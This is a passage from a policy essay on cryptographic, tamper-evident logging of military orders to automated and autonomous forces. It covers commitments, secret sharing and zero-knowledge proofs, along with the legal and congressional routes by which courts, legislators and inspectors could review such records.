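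If a change gets past that rule, the machine could act on the new setting until the next periodic check in *Law at the Speed of AI*. To cover that interval, each launch record should include hashes of the software, settings and standing instructions in force at the time.

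## Keeping the record secret and still reviewable

An enemy who reads order 418 at 09:30 can move its rocket launchers out of the target map square by 10:00, so the army cannot give outside holders the text of an order that still matters. But if it gives them nothing, it can rewrite the order after the grain truck burns. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. The army gives the holders a hash of the order now and the text later, and they check that the text produces the same hash.

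A commitment must be binding, so that the army cannot later produce a different order that matches it, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the order before it is revealed. A plain hash is binding but hides short orders poorly.

### Guessing an order from its hash

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a person's hashed age. If the age lies between 18 and 100, anyone can hash all 83 possibilities and see which one matches the original hash. Orders in a fixed format are almost as easy to guess. Suppose an enemy knows that an order names one of 12 companies, one of 10,000 map squares, one of 24 starting hours and one of 20 actions. That makes 57.6 million possible orders, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can test them all in about six seconds.

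The remedy is to join a random value, called a salt, to the order before hashing it. With a salt of 256 random bits, the enemy would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each guessed order. The army has to store the salt with the order and reveal them together, because the text alone no longer reproduces the hash.

Other parts of the record can also reveal the order. Anyone with Ruiz's public key could test guessed orders against her signature, so her chip should sign the salted hash. Each entry also needs its own salt, because the log's proof for order 3 includes the hash of order 4, and an inspector could test guesses against that hash if both orders used the same salt.

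### Opening one order, or one line of it

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, applies commitments to a North Korean declaration of nuclear sites. The United States wants a full list of the sites, which North Korea fears would serve as a list of targets. The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points over the country and commits to the contents of each point. Most points are empty, but a commitment to an empty point looks the same as any other. North Korea would hand over only the top hash of the tree, then open the commitment for one site at a time before each inspection. If American officials suspected a hidden site, they could name its coordinates and ask North Korea to show whether it had declared a site there.

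A command record could have one leaf for each map square and hour. For 100 squares over a day, that makes 2,400 leaves, and a proof for one of them needs 12 hashes. The army would have to hand over the top hash soon after the day ended, before it knew which strikes investigators would ask about. Investigators of the farmhouse strike would then ask the army to open the leaf for that square between 11:00 and 12:00. If the leaf contained "no order", the army could not later produce a backdated order.

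A reviewer may need only part of an order. To decide whether the grain truck was outside the permitted square, a court needs the boundary in order 418 but not the name of the informant who reported the launchers. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out an internet standard for this. Applied to an order, it works as follows:

1. Ruiz's computer gives each field its own salt and hashes the salt, the field's name and its content together.
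2. Ruiz signs the list of hashes.
3. The army sends the court the signed list, with the salt, name and content of the boundary field only.
4. The court hashes that field and looks for the result in the list.

The signature remains valid even though the other fields stay hidden. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a compact binary format, which would suit slow radio links better.

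Partial disclosure can mislead. If another field allowed the drones to pursue launchers beyond the square, an army that wanted to blame a software fault could disclose the boundary and withhold the exception. The standard also permits decoy hashes, which hide how many fields an order has, so the army could claim that the exception's hash was a decoy. A fixed form would prevent this. Every order would have the same fields in the same positions, with "none" in those it did not use, and a rule would list the fields the army must disclose together.

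### Splitting the key

The army can also encrypt each order and deposit the encrypted copy with an outside body. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, which their program derives from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot compute the others. This works while the auditor and the keeper of the batch key cooperate, but a court that compels the keeper to surrender that key can read every entry in the batch.

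Secret sharing divides a key among several custodians. If the key is 7, a program picks a random number, such as 4, and adds it once, twice and three times to get 11, 15 and 19. It gives 11 to the army, 15 to a court and 19 to a parliamentary committee, then erases the key. The court and the committee can see that the shares rise by 4 at each step, so they count back two steps from 15 to reach 7. A single share fits any key, because its holder does not know the size of the step. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number. The army cannot stop the other two from reading an order, and a spy who bribes one custodian learns nothing.

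Brömme suggests a related method for signing that requires several key holders to cooperate. A thief with only one holder's key could not sign a false log head.

### A system for secret surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combined several of these tools for the American courts. Federal judges order technology companies to hand over users' data, and they often seal the orders so that suspects do not find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal them and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public stronger assurance than this would, while revealing less about each case. They also considered deliberate abuse. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn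 prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Each participant posts entries to a public append-only log:

| Participant | What it posts |
|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date the seal expires |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, and a proof that the request fits a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it supplied, and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered |

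These are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, the agency can prove that it knows two texts and two salts that produce the judge's commitment and its own, and that both texts contain the same email address. Anyone can check the proof. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and compare it with the commitment. If pointing to one order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

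The courts can also publish totals without opening any case. Each judge splits a number, such as the orders she issued to Google, into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. Here is a version with three appeals courts that keep only the last two digits of each sum:

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, 5 orders | 37 | 52 | 16 | 105 | 05 |
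| Judge B, 9 orders | 64 | 20 | 25 | 109 | 09 |
| Each court's total | 01 | 72 | 41 | 114 | 14 |

The courts publish only the bottom row, which gives the correct total of 14. Nobody can recover Judge A's figure unless all three courts pool their shares. In the full system, the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 appeals courts' servers remains uncompromised.

Frankle and colleagues tested the system on one 16-core computer with invented data. Computing a total jointly among all the judges took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. When the 12 appeals courts did the computation instead, a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. Counting how many judges had exceeded a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes for large groups. A proof was 287 bytes and took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to make. Checking one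 took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if it covered 1,000 possible orders.

The proofs need a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions do the setup together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part of the secret numbers. For a command record, a defence ministry could not be trusted to do the setup alone.

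### Applying it to military orders

Much of this also applies to military orders and strikes. Headquarters could post a commitment to each order, and the recorder on a weapon could post one to each launch, with a proof that the position and time were within the order's limits. Commands could split their strike counts among several courts, so that parliament learned the national total but not any one command's count. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose similar proofs that a state's warheads comply with a treaty.

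However, the surveillance system relies on participants with different interests. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts log every order honestly. They accept that agencies and companies may be dishonest but expect them to expose each other, since a company can report a request that does not match the log. They concede that an agency and a company acting together could log nothing, and they rely on the trial judge to demand the missing entries if the data is used as evidence. In an army, the issuer, headquarters and the drone belong to one organisation, no judge approves the order, and most strikes never lead to a trial. The army would still need independent launch sensors and missile counts to detect unlogged strikes.

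Speed is another difference. Taking a minute to compute a proof hardly delays an investigation that lasts weeks, but at that rate, proofs for all 72,000 messages from Drone Company B's watch would occupy one computer for 50 days. The army could compute proofs only for launches, and do so after the mission.

The rules are also harder to check. A program can compare a missile's position with a boundary, but it has no formula for whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. The rules may be secret too, as rules of engagement often are. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses this problem in American intelligence law with proofs that officials' recorded actions are consistent with secret court decisions. An army could likewise commit to its rules of engagement and prove that an order complied with them. But the proof would succeed even if the rules allowed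 troops to fire on peaceful protesters, so at least one reviewer has to read the rules.

For especially sensitive secrets, Frankle and colleagues recommend Pedersen commitments, which keep the text hidden no matter how much computing power an attacker has. But they bind less strongly, because a state with a large quantum computer could open a commitment to a different text. A salted hash is therefore better for a record that a court may need in 2060.

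### What times and totals reveal

Each of Gubrud and Altmann's identifiers includes the time of an attack. A thief who broke into the treaty body's database could compare those times with reports of explosions and work out which state was behind a strike that it denied. Gubrud and Altmann expected the thief to find only "strings of gibberish".

Log heads reveal activity too, because each includes the number of entries so far. If a command usually adds 300 entries a night and one evening adds 3,000, anyone who sees the heads can guess that an operation is near. Frankle and colleagues describe a similar danger in quiet districts, where a gang might change its behaviour just from learning that the local judge had approved some surveillance. They suggest signatures that show an order came from one of a group of judges without showing which. A command could use such signatures to hide among others,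 but they would not conceal a surge across the whole force.

A constant flow of entries would hide changes in message traffic. Suppose the keeper issues a head every second and each head covers exactly 20 new entries, including dummies when there are too few real messages. Drone Company B sends fewer than seven messages a second, so most entries would be dummies even during an operation. The hashes would take up about 55 megabytes a day. If more than 20 messages arrived in a second, some would have to wait, and orders to stop should go first. Encrypted copies also need padding to a standard length, or a spy could tell a short recall from a long strike plan.

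The army could hide an unlawful order by claiming that its entry is a dummy. Each dummy should therefore be a commitment to the word "empty", and inspectors should be able to select supposed dummies at random and require the army to open them.

### When the text is missing

An archive of every order in readable form, along with the intelligence its issuer saw, would attract hostile spy services. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had broken into its personnel office's systems and stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Leaving the recordings with the state, as Altmann proposes, avoids creating a central target, but the state can say it has lost the files. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore call for a separate agreement on who stores the contents.

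Encrypting the copies and dividing the key among custodians reduces both risks. A spy would need the copies and at least two shares of the key. Cryptographers have also designed systems in which recovering each key takes a long computation, so corrupt custodians could open a few orders but not the whole archive.

The army could still cheat by depositing random characters in place of an encrypted order. Custodians can check for this by opening a random sample of the files. If 5% of the files are bad, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one file in 10,000 is bad, the same sample has a 0.6% chance of including it. Custodians could detect even a single bad file if each came with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains the order behind its commitment, though the proofs would take extra computing time.

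### Deleting contents but not the entry

Some contents, such as video of families in their homes, should eventually be erased. Kodathala's log encrypts the contents of each entry and can erase them while leaving the entry and its hash in place, so the chain still passes its checks and a reader can see that something was erased.

To erase an encrypted order in Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the army should destroy every encrypted copy of the entry. Destroying the entry's key, or even the batch key, achieves nothing while the master secret survives, because the program derives every batch key from that secret and can derive both keys again. Destroying the master secret along with both keys would also work, but the army would lose every other entry whose key it had not saved separately. It should also erase the salt, since anyone who kept it could test guesses at the order's contents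 against the surviving hash.

Crosby and Wallach show how a keeper can prove that it deleted only what an agreed rule allowed. Suppose the keeper must retain each entry until a set date, and each branch of the hash tree is labelled with the latest such date beneath it. In 2029 the keeper deletes a branch of weather reports labelled 2028 but keeps the branch's hash and label. An auditor can see from the label that no entry in the branch had to be kept past 2028. If the branch had contained order 418, which must be kept until 2077, the label would have shown that date or a later one, and the auditor could have seen that the deletion was improper.

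The proof is reliable only if the deletion dates are correct. An officer who entered a strike order as a weather report could have it destroyed on schedule, and the surviving hash would not show what it had been. Deletion therefore needs a separate rule from logging. Software could set the deletion date by type of order and prevent the issuer from moving it earlier. An investigation would suspend deletion, and two custodians would have to sign a log entry explaining any early erasure. Because there may be no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, strike orders should arguably have no deletion date.

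### Choosing the custodians

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The military | Secure buildings and staff who understand the orders | Can lose or withhold text that incriminates it |
| National archive | Experience of preserving files for decades | The government may be able to dismiss its head |
| Court | Independent judges who are used to sealed files | Usually acts only when someone brings a case |
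| Legislative committee | Opposition members have a motive to look | A loyal majority can block access, and members may leak |
| Foreign or treaty body | The state's leaders cannot order it to destroy its copies | Few armies would trust it with readable orders |

President Trump's dismissal of the Archivist of the United States in February 2025 shows that the weakness of an archive is real. A treaty body for autonomous weapons is still a distant prospect. Under the agenda of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Until such a body exists, an ally's audit office or a neutral state could take its place. If the two sides distrust each other's cryptography, they can each choose a hash function and combine the two so that the commitment holds if either function is secure, as Philippe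 and colleagues point out.

The military can keep its working copy and divide the other tasks among other holders. The foreign holder could receive only log heads, padded with dummies, which would reveal almost nothing and would survive a purge at home. The archive and the court could each store the encrypted orders. Deciding who should hold shares of the key is harder. If any two of the army, the court and the committee can open an order, a government that controls the army and the committee's majority can keep the court from reading it. A fourth share for the committee's opposition members would let them open it with the court, but a spy could then steal the two shares needed from any of four places. Even when the custodians hold enough shares to read the order, legal privileges may still block disclosure.

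## What courts, legislatures and inspectors can do with the record

A prosecutor who has order 418 in readable form must still persuade a judge to admit it as evidence, and Ruiz can still deny that she gave it.

### Getting the file admitted

Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence made the first step easier in American courts when they took effect in December 2017. Until then, a party with a computer record often had to bring in a witness to vouch for it, even if nobody doubted it. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets such a person certify that a copy is exact, usually by comparing its hash with the original's. The party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. If Ruiz were an American officer facing a court-martial, the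 Military Rules of Evidence would apply. Changes to the federal rules become part of them after 18 months unless the president decides otherwise.

A Rule 902(14) certificate would not expose an edit made before the file was copied. If Ruiz's friend in the records office moved the boundary on Monday and an investigator copied the file on Tuesday, the hashes of the file and the copy would match. To expose the edit, the prosecutor would also need an outside holder to produce the log head it received before Monday, with a proof that the original order was in the log.

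According to the official notes to both rules, a certificate settles only authenticity. In one of their examples, a certificate shows what a web page contained, but the defendant can still argue that someone else posted the words. Ruiz could likewise argue that someone else used her smart card.

The hearsay rule, which bars using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true, is a smaller obstacle. An order is an instruction, so the prosecutor offers it to show that Ruiz gave it, not that its contents are true. Machine data usually falls outside the rule too. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed by Google Earth's software was not hearsay, because no person had asserted anything. A model's explanation of why it chose a target is more doubtful evidence. In 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which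 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents.

### What the record could prove about a commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes the state of mind of the person who issued an order central to a case. The record entries a prosecutor needs depend on the charge.

| Allegation | State of mind to prove | Useful entries |
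|---|---|---|
| Ruiz ordered an attack on civilians | She meant to attack civilians | The order, and reports of refugees that she opened before signing |
| Ruiz launched an attack that would do clearly excessive harm to civilians | She knew how much harm to expect | The estimate on her screen when she approved |
| Her general failed to stop crimes by his forces | He knew or should have known | Reports he received, when he opened them and what he did next |
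| A civilian minister failed to stop them | He knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Briefings he received and his replies |

The last two rows come from Article 28, on command responsibility. Its "should have known" standard for military commanders is lower than the standard applied at Captain Medina's court-martial in 1971. The judge told the panel it could convict Medina for his men's killings only if he had actually known of them, and the panel acquitted him.

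Suppose a report of the farmhouse strike reached the general's headquarters at 12:10, he opened it at 12:14, and his drones hit a second farmhouse at 15:00. If the log contains no order to halt or investigate between 12:14 and 15:00, he will struggle to deny knowledge. If the report had instead sat unopened among 72,000 messages on his system, a court would have to decide whether he should have found it. Sending a commander everything therefore gives him an excuse for missing a report, and a better system would send him a few alerts and log when he opened each one.

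Liability under Article 28 also depends on whether the commander took all necessary and reasonable measures. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges, by three votes to two, overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties of commanding troops from another country. A general who can halt every connected drone with one message could less plausibly cite such difficulties, and the log would record whether he sent the message.

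Article 28 also has a gap for automated forces, because it makes a commander answerable for crimes that his forces commit, and a drone cannot commit a crime. If drone 5 hit the farmhouse because of a software fault, there may be no crime for which the general can share responsibility. A prosecutor would have to charge him directly and show that he knew such strikes would follow in the ordinary course of events. The log might prove that if it recorded twenty earlier errors and showed that he had opened a report on each, but one earlier error would hardly be enough.

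The defence of superior orders still matters to people who work in an AI-operated force, such as a technician who lowers the drones' threshold for a strike because an officer told him to. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the defence applies to war crimes only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The technician could produce the signed instruction, whereas Calley, at his trial for the My Lai killings, had to rely on other men's memories of what Medina had told them. Prosecutors could also use the log to convict the technician if it showed that he had opened a warning about the families in the target area.

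### Cases that judges decline to hear

American judges have dismissed many lawsuits over military action before reaching these questions, in some cases because of secrecy. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing three civilian engineers and others on board. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without any judge reading it.

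Courts still use the *Reynolds* test for the state-secrets privilege. The department head must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure carries a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If so, the plaintiff must do without the evidence, and the judge may dismiss the case if it cannot continue without risking exposure of those secrets.

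The Air Force later declassified the report, and an engineer's daughter found it online in 2000. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields but gave no details of the secret equipment. If an outside party had held a hash of the report, it could have proved in 2000 that nobody had altered the report since 1948, but it would not have helped the widows in 1953. Being able to reveal individual fields of an order might help such plaintiffs, because a judge could release the boundary of a strike area and keep the source of the intelligence secret.

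In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors offer a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge finds that the defendant needs the document itself and the government refuses to disclose it, the judge can dismiss the charges. Ruiz could therefore ask for the most sensitive parts of the record, hoping the government would drop the case rather than release them.

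Immunity protects the government and the president. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States for negligence, excludes injuries in foreign countries and injuries from wartime combat. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. It also barred prosecutors from using a president's private records to probe an immune act, even in a trial over other conduct. A court might treat a signed presidential order in a command record as one of those private records.

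The political-question doctrine excludes disputes that judges think the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. It blocked two lawsuits over American strikes, and better evidence about the orders would not have changed either outcome. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to chemical weapons. An appeals court dismissed the owners' lawsuit in 2010 because judging it would have meant second-guessing the decision to attack. The same court applied that ruling in *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), brought by relatives of two Yemeni men, a preacher and a policeman, killed in a 2012 drone strike.

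That leaves criminal prosecution as the main route to an American court, and the executive branch decides whom to prosecute. A president can also pardon people after they are convicted. In 2013 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant Clint Lorance of murder after members of his own platoon testified that he had ordered fire on unarmed Afghans. President Trump pardoned him in 2019. A record may therefore be more useful if it survives into another administration or reaches a foreign court.

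Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal in the Yemeni case, but she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the president if judges did not.

### What Congress is entitled to see

Congress already requires written orders for covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role. The president must approve each one in a signed document called a finding. Congress tightened this rule in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair.

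- The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours.
- It cannot approve an action that has already happened, or one that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.
- It must name every government agency that will take part.
- The president must report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, and must give reasons for doing so.

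Another section of the same law bars agencies from spending money on a covert action without a finding. The rule establishes who issued the finding and when, and gives a copy to people outside the executive branch. But no technical check reveals an unreported operation, and the eight people who read a finding can do little about it because they may not discuss it.

The rule also exempts "traditional" military activities, which would cover most orders to automated forces. For those, Congress usually gets a notice rather than the order itself. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a lethal or capture operation outside a declared theatre of active conflict. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Neither notice would have to include Ruiz's order, the information on her screen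 or the drone's data.

### The boat-strike video

Congress had to bargain for such records in 2025. On 2 September, the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. Two of them survived the first strike and were in the water or on the wreckage when another strike killed them. By the end of the year, US strikes on such boats had killed more than 100 people.

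In November the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. He denied it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who had commanded the operation, told lawmakers in December that he had received no such order. As with Medina's briefing, the dispute was over spoken words, and video of the boat could show the survivors but not what was said.

The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee had already asked for the written orders that autumn. Congress then used the annual defence bill to withhold a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees the orders behind the strikes and unedited video of them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Senate passed the $901 billion bill by 77 votes to 20 on 17 December.

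The pressure produced limited access. Members of both armed services committees watched the full video of the 2 September attack on the day of the Senate vote, but Hegseth refused to release it to the public. The law also covered video of the other strikes. The travel money was probably not the only reason for the access, because both committees had opened inquiries after the Post's report and Bradley had shown the video to senior members on 4 December.

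Those members disagreed about what they had seen. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs and stay in the fight, while Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two people in distress on a wrecked vessel. The difference is legally decisive, because the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. A tamper-evident log would have shown both men that the video was complete, which neither seriously disputed. They would have learned more about what Bradley believed from a signed order stating his reasons, logged before the second strike.

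Congress could withhold money because it had a must-pass bill and members of both parties wanted the records. Without such a bill, a request can be easy to ignore. On 12 June 2026, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about autonomous weapons and asked for answers within two weeks (Gallego, 2026), but an individual senator cannot compel a reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies it, and a civil suit to enforce the subpoena can outlast the Congress that issued it.

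### Inspectors who can lose their jobs

An inspector general investigates a department from within. Federal law gives inspectors general access to all of their department's records, which is more than a court or committee normally gets. The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom, because the defence secretary can stop an investigation that needs sensitive information about operational plans or intelligence if he decides that stopping it is necessary for national security. He must then explain his decision to Congress. This power would clearly cover an inquiry into order 418.

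The Pentagon inspector general's December 2025 report on Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, shows how a poor record hampers an investigation. Hegseth had sent details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone in March. He declined an interview and gave a short written statement. Some of the messages had been set to delete themselves, so the investigators had to rely partly on the text published by *The Atlantic*, which had it only because someone had mistakenly added its editor to the chat.

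Inspectors general are also easy to remove. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and specific reasons that the law required. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. An inspector who can be removed this way might still read the log, but would have reason to hesitate before reporting on the president's orders.

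The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is harder to remove than an inspector general. The term is 15 years, and only Congress can end it early. GAO audits the executive branch for Congress and can sue an agency for records, although the president can block a suit over foreign intelligence activities. With enough security-cleared staff, GAO could review the command record more independently than the inspector general.

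### What the current rules require

The US government has two main policies on military AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs the approval and testing of weapons that can select targets themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, aims to speed up the adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. Congress has added a reporting rule, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It is also considering requiring targeting records, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

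Outside American law, the closest texts are the EU's AI Act and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States drafted and more than 50 states have endorsed.

| Text | Must anyone log orders? | Must anyone keep the log? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | No | No | No rule |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, but weapons must use auditable technology and data | No | "Relevant personnel" |
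| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | No | No | Congress receives notice of waivers, not orders |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | No, but it covers data and logic behind the choice of targets | Yes, for targeting data | Controllers receive monitoring data |
| Political Declaration | No, but documentation must be auditable | No | "Relevant defense personnel" |
| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk civilian systems | At least six months | Regulators, on request, with military systems exempt |

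NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties "at every level of command", but does not specify what evidence they must keep. Its rules on suppliers are stricter. An agency head who keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days, and may not delegate the task. The White House could have imposed a similar duty for orders to autonomous weapons. The memorandum does call for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", which could yet cover orders. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

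The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon appears not to have released a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. It requires anti-tamper mechanisms to keep unauthorised people from interfering with the weapon, but these would not stop an army from editing its own files. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. Unarmed drones sent only to watch a road would fall outside it, and so, arguably, would the planning AI that assigned drones 3 and 8 their task.

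Such exclusions make the definition of an autonomous weapon a poor basis for a logging duty. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what the term means. A duty to log every order to automated forces would avoid that disagreement.

The act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress would learn that a drone had skipped senior review, but not what orders the drone later received.

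The Senate committee's bill goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous systems to record their target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records could explain why drone 3 mistook a grain truck for a launcher. They might not show who sent it there, because the requirement as described covers the machine's choice of target and not the human order. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds, to check that weapons work as intended.

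The committee finished its draft on 10 June. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Another text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The duty to keep targeting records will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes it. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' summer versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

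The EU's AI Act shows that legislators can write a detailed logging rule. It requires systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits to log the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lent such a system to the police, the exemption would no longer cover it.

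No treaty fills the gap. States were due to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026, but a new protocol adopted there would not bind anyone yet, because protocols to that convention take effect six months after 20 states accept them. Much of the international debate has in any case concerned supervision. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states endorsed in September 2025. An officer could meet either standard without leaving reliable evidence of what she ordered.

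### Logs as federal records

Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and designate them as federal records. An order to a drone is arguably already a federal record, since the term covers most information that agencies create or receive in public business and should preserve as evidence. But an agency might classify machine logs as "transitory" and destroy them once it no longer needs them. An explicit designation with a long retention period would prevent that.

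Anyone who wilfully destroys federal records can face up to three years in prison. If an agency loses records, its head must notify the national archivist and, with the archivist's help, ask the attorney general to act to recover them. The president can dismiss all three officials. Separate rules leave the president's papers largely under his control while he is in office. A logging statute would have to include orders sent to automated forces in the command record, even if the president signed them.

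Forethought also proposes that software automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally something like a congressional committee or the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. The overseers' workload would depend on what the software screened. Suppose a force issues 10,000 orders a month, five of them unlawful, and the software catches four of the five but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The overseers would receive about 204 flags, four of them genuine, and ten cleared staff each reading five a day would need about four days to review them. If the software screened all 72,000 messages from Drone Company B's three-hour watch, the same error rate would produce about 1,440 false alarms. Flagging should therefore start with orders, launches and changes to settings.

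The flags should also go directly to the overseers. If they went through the defence secretary's office, the office could hold back the ones about the secretary. Forethought would add legal protection for whistleblowers who take national-security concerns to Congress, and more capacity for GAO to audit military AI. Those measures would help with the telephone calls and unlogged orders that software cannot detect.

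The opposing view is that accountability belongs inside the chain of command. The White House's memorandum traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and blames earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI. The case for this view is reasonable. Commanders know the mission and the enemy, while outside readers may use weeks of hindsight to judge a decision made in seconds. Each additional reader could also leak the record. The armed forces have their own investigators and courts, and a court-martial convicted Calley. Forethought concedes in a footnote that its rules might slow adoption, and favours safeguards that do not reduce capability much.

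The objection about speed applies mainly to approvals before an attack, because logging an order takes a fraction of a second and auditing it a month later doesn't slow the operation. The argument from military justice is strong when a junior officer breaks the rules and a superior wants to know, but much weaker when the unlawful order comes from the top, because the investigators would answer to the person who gave it. Congress faced that difficulty in the boat-strike dispute, where Hegseth controlled the recordings and orders that might have cleared or incriminated him.

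The risk to candour is harder to dismiss. Officers who expect hostile readers may record their reasons in less detail, or decide more by telephone before anyone signs. Reviewers would then have a less informative record than they have now.

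## Whether being recorded changes conduct: the measured evidence

An officer who moves a decision to the telephone for fear of hostile readers takes the log seriously, but that does not mean the log would stop the same officer from giving an unlawful order. Nobody has run a trial comparing commanders whose orders were logged with commanders whose orders were not. The nearest evidence comes from research on police officers, hospital staff, truck drivers and mayors, and on whether governments kill fewer civilians when an international court might prosecute them.

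### Two views of deterrence

On one view, the certainty of being identified is enough to deter misconduct. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) applies this idea to the police. It argues that people follow social norms when they know someone is watching, and that a running camera makes it almost certain that misconduct will come to light. A command record would put someone who issues orders in a similar position. Colonel Ruiz would know before signing order 418 that she could not later dispute its wording, as Calley and Medina could with a spoken briefing. She also could not know who would read the order in twenty years, when the government that protects her may be gone.

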